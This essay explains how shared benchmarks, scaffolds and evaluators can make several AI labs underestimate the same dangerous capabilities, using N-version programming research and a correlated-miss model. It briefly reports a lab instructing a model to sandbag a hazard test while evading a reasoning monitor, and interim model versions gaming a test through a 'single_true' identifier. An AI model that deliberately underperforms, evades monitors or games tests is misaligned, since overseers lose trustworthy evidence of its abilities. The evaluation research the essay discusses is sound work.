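# How shared capability tests can lead frontier AI labs to underestimate the same abilities

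## How a model's abilities are tested before release

Before releasing a model, AI developers test what it can do, for instance whether it could break into a well-defended computer network or talk a beginner through growing a virus. These tests are called capability evaluations. Other tests measure what a model tends to do, since a model that can write a working cyberattack may still decline nearly every time someone asks for one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that a demonstration that a system can complete a task gives little information about when it will attempt it.

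Developers share much of this work. They often use the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. They also prepare their models for testing in similar ways, and some give early access to the same third-party evaluators, such as METR, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Sharing saves effort and makes results easier to compare. But a fault in a shared part of the process can lower several labs' results for the same ability at once, and their agreement then looks like stronger evidence than it is. Understanding when this happens requires knowing how a single result is produced.

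### One test from start to finish

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra along with a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, among other tests, a small one of laboratory know-how in biology that is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Developers first decide which dangers to test for, usually with outside experts, in a process called threat modelling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, is about severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An amateur with a pathogen could cause that much harm, so OpenAI asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Threat modelling misses dangers that nobody thought of.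 *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that models learn from far more varied material than any person does, and may therefore be good at things the experts would never think to test.

Next, the developer needs tasks. Testers can't have novices make a real pathogen, so they use proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main things novices lack is hands-on laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the tricks that practitioners know but papers leave out. It worked with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering the five stages of creating a biological threat. It never published the questions, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

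The Frontier Model Forum's industry report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes a bottleneck assessment, in which experts identify a missing skill that stands in the way of harm and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. If it can't, they conclude that the risk stays low. This conclusion holds only if the experts picked the right bottleneck, since a model might fail on the chosen skill and still help in some way that nobody evaluated. The report also notes that someone could combine two models with complementary strengths to get past obstacles that would stop either one alone, a possibility that single-model tests can't catch.

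The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. For 60 multiple-choice questions, this takes little more than a sensible prompt and room to reason. Longer tasks take much more work, because the model also needs a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. It needs a token budget too, which limits how much text it may read and write on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists further techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

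Each of these choices can lower the model's score. A prompt may be clumsy, a tool may not work, or the token budget may run out while the model is still making progress. AISI published results in March 2026 suggesting that testing with modest token limits underestimates what models can do on cyber tasks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of biology trials in which expert teams working with its model Claude Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

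A lab may also evaluate an earlier checkpoint than the one it ships, because training continues during testing. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May 2026, the checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model can also lose credit by refusing questions it could answer. Labs train their models to decline dangerous requests, and questions that test for dangerous knowledge tend to look like dangerous requests. Labs can test a "helpful-only" version, with that training removed or reduced, but this does not reliably raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. Labs can also correct for refusals afterwards, as OpenAI did with the 60 questions.

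Astra scored 63.33% on them, or 38 out of 60. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 out of 60. So the model refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer on about 16 questions and got about 6 wrong. The 90% is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have missed some of the 16 if it had tried to answer them fully. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, corrects its own scores by dropping refused questions from the count, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%.

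Scoring rules can hide ability in other ways. A second test in the same card, made up of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, gives credit only for responses that pick out every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who set the baseline averaged 22.1%, so a score of 30% may look poor on its own but is above the expert average. For agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, testers often report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time.

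All of this scoring also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately gotten wrong. The experiment shows that such underperformance would be hard to catch, but it doesn't show whether models ever do this without being told to.

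Finally, the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI calls its threshold for help to novices "High". Each test has a score that represents this threshold, derived from human experts, and on the 60 questions it is 80%. Three other tests apply to the same threshold.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Stand-in for the threshold |
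|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (the 60 questions) | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The treatment of refusals changes the result only in the first row, where Astra would have fallen well short of the experts without the correction.

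Choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement, and a threshold that is too high can cause a lab to miss a dangerous ability, just as a score that is too low can. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts for its newer tests of a still more dangerous level, "Critical", and still describes the choice of threshold as difficult. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. The test then no longer separates them, so a much stronger new model can appear only slightly better. OpenAI suspects that the 60 questions have reached this point and may retire them.

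Three of the four results were above the line, so OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and kept the matching safeguards, though it acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change its decision. Other decisions rely on a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the company's upper biological threshold partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below it. This is reasonable unless better tools would remove those weaknesses, in which case the decision depends on the test setup rather than the model. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's threshold decisions come down to "vibes", but that most of them turn out well.

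### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

Barnett and Thiergart treat a model's success on a task, such as breaking into a test network, as conclusive evidence that it can do that task. The evidence is nearly conclusive if the model did the task the intended way. On one protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers to look for from an identifier containing the phrase "single_true". When a model fails, it may lack the ability, it may have declined, or the prompt, tools, budget or version may have been wrong. The score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI therefore calls its own evaluations a lower bound on what Astra can do, and adds that more prompting, fine-tuning (a little further training for the task), longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more ability.

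The difference between a model's score with one test setup and its score with a better setup is usually called the elicitation gap. For example, if a model completes 30 of 100 tasks with a plain scaffold and 55 with a better one, the gap is 25 percentage points. If the developer's threshold is 50 tasks, the same model falls well below it with the plain scaffold and above it with the better one.

Real gaps can be much larger. In an old example that Barnett and Thiergart give, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a 2024 benchmark, and 71% after other researchers built a new scaffold for it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2026 work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks for agents. Any measured gap is a minimum, because a gap becomes visible only once someone has found the better setup.

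When a model fails a test for an ability, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it. For example, a tester might think there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill, and use a test that models without the skill never pass. If the test detects the skill 90% of the time, a failure should lower the tester's estimate to about 9%. If it detects the skill only 40% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 38%. Testers rarely know how often their test would detect the skill.

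Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful. It argues that for misuse by people, testers don't need to find everything a model can do. They only need to be better at drawing out ability than the people they are worried about, and a hundred full-time contractors probably are better at it than a few lone terrorists. This seems right, and Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of it in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations meet the standard. But a test result becomes less reliable over time, because scaffolds keep improving after release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish each result as a lower bound, with the test conditions, so that others can see which methods were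 not tried.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty, and that a model quite often fails a task because it can't do it. These gaps therefore don't make a low score evidence of a hidden danger.

### When several labs miss the same ability

Suppose a second lab runs the same 100 tasks with the same plain scaffold, and its model completes 33, though it would complete 58 with the better scaffold. This result adds very little to the first lab's 30, even though both are well under 50 and seem to confirm each other, because the same limitation held back both models. If the second lab had built its own scaffold, it might have found the ability. The value of a second test depends on how strongly its errors are correlated with those of the first.

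Shared faults in capability tests matter because any developer can release a model without asking the others. Suppose five labs have models with the same dangerous ability. If their tests have unrelated faults, one or two labs may underestimate the ability and release with light safeguards, but the rest will probably notice it, add protections or wait, and perhaps publish something that leads the others to recheck their models. Labs do act on worrying results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. If the same fault lowers all five labs' results, no lab has a reason to be careful or a warning to give the others.

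A joint miss is an ability that more than one lab's model had at release but that no developer's evaluations had detected by then. Abilities that arrived with a later update don't count. Outsiders have the most trouble checking whether any developer had detected the ability, since labs don't publish every test they run. Often they can establish only that nobody had reported it.

Many well-known cases meet only some of the conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% probably meets the first, because the scaffold changed while the model stayed the same, but a result for one lab's model can't show whether the third is met. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded on "Cooling Tower", so the earlier checkpoint may not have had the ability. Astra's 63.33% was not a miss, because OpenAI noticed the refusals and corrected for them before release.

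## Why separate tests can fail on the same abilities

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same job, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, any two programs fail together on only one input in a million. Very reliable systems would then be fairly cheap to build, if people who work apart make different mistakes.

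### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The question mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already relied on two separately written programs to control its flaps. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million randomly generated inputs and compared its answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

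Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. That is about ten times the 127 or so inputs that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because they turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart. The students seem to have misunderstood the same things. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

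About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and routine testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. Something similar could happen at AI labs. A lab's own checks will probably catch a broken tool or a badly formatted prompt, but are less likely to catch the whole field's mistaken belief about what a dangerous ability looks like.

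Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students, among them John Kelly, objected to the result. They argued that the programs were small, that students had written them as coursework without a proper development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with stricter rules, which had turned up hardly any identical faults.

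Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a better record than any the UCLA group had published. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which Kelly took part in. It also found that failures were not independent.

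The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied and acknowledged that all the university experiments, including their own, had used students.

Extra programs are still useful despite this result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that voted on each answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been several hundred times as reliable.

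### How isolated teams come to fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and the paper defines θ(x) as the proportion of all programmers who would get input x wrong. Two programmers who work in complete isolation fail independently on any particular input, but their failures are correlated across all inputs because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

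The same mathematics works for tests. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to methods for finding faults in a program, where θ becomes the chance that a method misses a given fault. For capability evaluations, x is an ability that a model has, and θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen lab's evaluation misses it. Two isolated labs both miss ability x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all abilities gives the chance that both labs miss a randomly chosen one:

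E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over abilities, so E[θ]² is the figure for independent misses. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much θ differs between abilities. It is zero if every ability is equally hard to detect and positive otherwise. So whenever some abilities are harder to detect than others, two labs will both miss an ability more often than if their misses were independent.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that 90% of abilities are easy to detect, so that each lab misses them with probability 0.05, and that the other 10% are hard, so that each lab misses them with probability 0.95. On average, a lab misses 14% of abilities. If misses were independent, four labs would all miss the same ability with probability 0.14⁴, or 0.04%. The correct calculation treats the easy and hard abilities separately:

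0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.081

All four labs therefore miss 8.1% of abilities, about 210 times the independent figure, and nearly all of these are hard ones.

| Number of labs | All miss it, if misses were independent | All miss it, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 8.1% |

If the labs' misses were independent, each extra lab would cut the chance that all of them miss an ability by a factor of about seven. In the example, the third and fourth labs barely reduce that chance, because they nearly always miss the same hard abilities as the other labs.

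These numbers are invented, and the factor of 210 depends on them. If each lab had an 8% chance of missing each ability in one half of the abilities and a 20% chance in the other half, the average miss rate would still be 14%, but all four labs would miss only 0.08% of abilities, about twice the figure for independent misses. So it's hard to estimate how often labs fail together from their average miss rate alone. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point about software, where a low error rate doesn't imply independent errors. They had no data on θ either, so they tried distributions that seemed reasonable. Under one of these, a system needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

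### What sharing adds

The calculation so far assumes that the labs share nothing, so some joint misses would happen even if every lab wrote its own benchmarks and built its own scaffolds. A joint miss alone is therefore not evidence that sharing caused it.

Sharing a test can add to the problem. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, studied what happens when two teams use the same set of tests to find and fix faults in their programs. An unlucky choice of tests then affects both programs, rather than just one as it would if the teams drew their tests separately. This shared effect adds another variance term to the chance of joint failure.

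Suppose half of the benchmarks that labs might choose would reveal an ability and the other half would not. Two labs that choose separately will both miss the ability 25% of the time. If they agree to use a single benchmark, they will both miss it 50% of the time, even though each lab's own chance of missing it is still 50%. An outside evaluator that works for several labs can have the same effect.

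The harm from sharing comes from using one benchmark in place of two. Popov and Littlewood note that when tests cost much more to write than to run, two teams may do better to pool their tests and each run all of them. If the two labs in the example pooled their separately chosen benchmarks, they would still both miss the ability 25% of the time, but each lab's own miss rate would fall from 50% to 25%.

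### When labs use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that everyone finds the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and allowed teams to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. If lab A misses ability x with probability θ_A(x) and lab B misses it with probability θ_B(x), the chance that both miss a random ability is:

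E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if lab B tends to miss the same abilities as lab A, and negative if lab B tends to detect the abilities that lab A misses. When it is negative, the joint miss rate is lower than it would be if the labs' misses were independent.

If each lab still finds 10% of abilities hard, with the same probabilities as before, but no ability is hard for both, each lab still misses 14% of abilities on average. But both labs miss the same ability only 1.15% of the time, compared with 2.0% if their misses were independent and 9.3% when they find the same abilities hard.

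A negative covariance is probably too much to hope for in practice. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues mention one software dataset with a negative covariance, but they call it rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming one in a real system. Knight and Leveson's data gave a positive covariance. Even so, two different methods that are about equally good should produce fewer joint failures than one method used twice. A much weaker second method may not help, because it can miss so many abilities that the joint miss rate goes up.

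Using different methods may help more with testing than with programming. Littlewood and colleagues thought in 2000 that real benefits were more plausible for fault-finding methods, because testers can aim them at different kinds of fault. If one lab tests for biological risk with multiple-choice questions, another set of multiple-choice questions will probably have many of the same blind spots. A trial in which novices use the model in a real laboratory would be slower and more expensive, but would probably have different blind spots.

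### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Labs hire from each other, read each other's papers and copy each other's tests. Programmers also tend to have similar educations and use the same reference books, so Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the earlier models to teams that influence one another. They found that contact can help as well as harm. For example, a correction to the specification removes a likely cause of faults in every program, but it can also spread one team's view of the problem to all the others. Similarly, if one lab publishes a better scaffold, every lab may find more abilities, but the abilities they still miss may become more alike. Joint miss rates could therefore be higher or lower than a model of isolated labs predicts.

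AI labs also test different models, and one model may have an ability that another lacks, or may show it with much less prompting. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, by contrast, all received the same inputs, and each input had one correct answer. The 8.1% in the example covers only abilities that all four models have. It also gives every ability equal weight, so a lab could have a low average miss rate and still miss the few abilities that matter most.

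The largest gap is that nobody has measured θ for capability evaluations. Estimating it for a single ability would take many independent attempts to detect that ability, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues describes a similar difficulty in software, where estimating θ for one input would take many separately written programs. Knight and Leveson could use a reference program to detect when all 27 students' programs were wrong. Labs have no such reference for what a model can do, so an ability that every lab misses doesn't appear in anyone's data until somebody finds it.

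Researchers might still be able to partly measure whether teams tend to miss the same abilities. Several teams could separately test one model known to have certain abilities, without being told what they are, and researchers could count how many teams find each one. This would only cover abilities that somebody had already detected.

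## Which tests the labs share, and where those tests stop measuring

The harm from shared benchmarks depends on how much the labs' tests overlap and on what the shared tests fail to measure. System cards are the best public evidence of overlap because they list many of the tests a lab ran before release.

### The tests in recent system cards

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the safety tests that eight developers had described for their leading models. It found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta described its tests only in general terms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave enough detail to compare.

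All four labs used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has the same kind of questions that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra. Three used at least part of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. The labs' tests of hacking and AI research overlapped less. Anthropic and xAI both used Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. To see how close their models were to automating AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real software bugs, while Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR.

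The table below adds tests from later documents, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. Some of the cyber entries come from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI collected public results on about fifteen benchmarks. A test is "shared" if at least two of the four developers name it, "adapted" if a developer changed its questions or format, and "private" if a developer wrote or commissioned it for its own use.

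| Risk area | Test | Developers that name it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Shared, in several versions |
| Biology and chemistry | LAB-Bench (FutureHouse) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Shared; OpenAI adapted one part |
| Biology and chemistry | WMDP | Google DeepMind, xAI | Shared |
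| Biology and chemistry | Tacit knowledge questions, Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench | OpenAI | Private |
| Biology and chemistry | Long-form virology tasks | Anthropic | Private |
| Cybersecurity | Cybench | Anthropic, xAI | Shared |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | Anthropic, xAI | Shared |
| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench | OpenAI, xAI | Shared; OpenAI adapted it |
| Cybersecurity | CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Shared |
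| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | Anthropic, OpenAI | Shared |
| Cybersecurity | Firefox 147, OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | Private |
| Cybersecurity | Simulated company networks | OpenAI | Private |
| AI research | SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, OpenAI | Shared; Anthropic used a harder subset |
| AI research | RE-Bench (METR) | Google DeepMind | Adapted, with two tasks left out |
| AI research | In-house research and engineering tasks | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Private |

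Biology has the most overlap, and all four developers depend on questions from the same two organisations. SecureBio also tests some models itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that used SecureBio's own benchmarks. If SecureBio is wrong about what makes virology dangerous, the error could affect both OpenAI's tests and the outside check on them.

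Adapted tests can also spread between labs. ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, consists of questions about problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI changed it from multiple choice to open-ended answers, and by July 2026 xAI's card for Grok 4.5 also listed an open-ended ProtocolQA. xAI's next card, in August, added CVE-Bench, which OpenAI already used.

Private tests are less likely to lead several labs to underestimate the same ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test that asks a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A flaw in Bio-Probe would mislead only OpenAI, but outsiders would have trouble finding the flaw. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so it may have little influence on decisions.

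### Do the labs share as much as the table suggests?

A much larger count suggests less overlap between developers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

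Baack and colleagues' study is good evidence about how labs advertise, but it doesn't settle how far their safety tests overlap, because it covers press releases and company blog posts and deliberately leaves out system cards. They argue that developers choose benchmarks partly to present their progress in a way that helps them in the market. A lab that wants to stand out has a reason to advertise tests that its rivals don't use, but no similar reason to choose an unusual virology test. The 63.2% figure also counts a benchmark that one developer mentioned once the same as one that most developers used all year.

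*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. Of the nine families of safety benchmarks it assessed, seven appeared in only one report. That is a higher share than Baack and colleagues found, though in a tiny sample. The other two, the virology test and LAB-Bench, appeared in all three.

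The labs used mostly different tests, but two were common to all of them. How independent the labs' conclusions were depends on how much weight each lab gave those two, which outsiders can't easily tell. None of the three labs stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion, fully described how it had prepared its model for the tests, or showed an example question. Reed and colleagues left out trials with human novices and open-ended probing by experts, where the labs' methods may differ more.

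Counting tests by name can also understate overlap, because separate tests may be alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, sometimes ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. This gives some support to the worry that separate multiple-choice tests share blind spots, but doesn't prove it, because a model that is better at most things will rank higher on most tests.

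### How a ceiling hides differences between models

The virology test, one of two tests that appear in all three reports, had a problem that may have affected two labs. OpenAI tested o3 on a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On this version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later ran both models on the all-or-nothing version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

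Reed and colleagues suggest that the early single-answer version, which was easier, may have been saturated at around 59%. The question sets also differed slightly, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference. Google DeepMind used the same version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any ceiling would have limited its score too. OpenAI has since moved to the harder format.

The reason that ceilings hide progress is easiest to see in item response theory, a method from educational testing that Anthropic and Epoch AI both use to combine benchmark results. In its simplest form, a model with ability a succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability:

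P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds 50% of the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%. But if the model is already four units above the task's difficulty, one more unit raises its success rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a benchmark of 35 such tasks, that means solving less than half an additional task on average.

Cybench reached its ceiling in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, so a more skilled model could not score higher on them. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

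The ceiling can also be well below 100%. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known software flaw and asks it to trigger that flaw, across 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview scored 83%, but Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is already close to saturated because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Frontier models crash the software more than 95% of the time if any flaw is accepted. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. ExploitGym, a newer test with 898 flaws, has an even lower ceiling. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack, so a model that scores 60% may have done nearly everything possible.

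Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which hid the gap between the two models. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. The gap became visible only with harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks into one index, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the recent trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

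Saturation was only part of the explanation, because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

Harder tests don't stay hard for long. ExploitBench asks a model to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Epoch AI called it unsaturated in June 2026. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in saying so, but the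 ExploitBench result makes his claim more plausible.

This problem also affects time horizons, even though they have no maximum score, because METR can only estimate a model's horizon well if some of its tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

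The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than 12 times the bottom. Software time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers roughly two years of progress. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would be barely better than Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At the upper end, it could do work that would take a person more than a week. METR also had to estimate how long people would take on many of the longest tasks, rather than timing them, which adds to the uncertainty.

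A wide interval doesn't mean that the central estimate is too low. A test's ceiling leads a lab to underestimate a model only if the next capability threshold is above the ceiling, or if the lab is relying on evidence that the new model is no better than the last one. If the threshold is below the ceiling, a model that reaches the ceiling has crossed the threshold, and the lab knows it has to act. But when two models both score near the ceiling, the new one will nearly always look no better than the old one, as o3 did compared with o1.

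A test can also fail to distinguish models at the bottom of its scale. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, gives credit only when a model completes a whole simulated attack. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. One of those two may have come much closer to completing an attack than the other, but the scores can't show it. Irregular told Epoch AI that the labs' results on this test are comparable, which is a benefit of sharing it.

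### Faults in the answer key

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can lower every lab's score on the same questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, and estimated that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. A model would have lost credit for answering such a question correctly. Developers evidently kept using the test despite these errors, since Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 announcements came after the review was published.

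SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault. It was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, and the fourth among developers of closed models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

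Remembering a solution makes a model look more capable than it is, while getting no credit for a correct fix makes it look less capable. Both faults would affect every lab that used the benchmark, and a score alone can't show which had more effect. Labs didn't all drop the benchmark at once. Anthropic still reported results on it for Mythos Preview in April and discussed whether its models had seen the problems before.

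### Abilities that no test covers

A saturated benchmark at least shows that a model is good at something, but labs have no score for an ability if nobody has written a test for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting flaws already described. The closest was Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, which also measures exploitation.

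Without a benchmark, Epoch AI had to look at what happened when companies used Mythos Preview. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the rise may partly reflect how hard people were looking.

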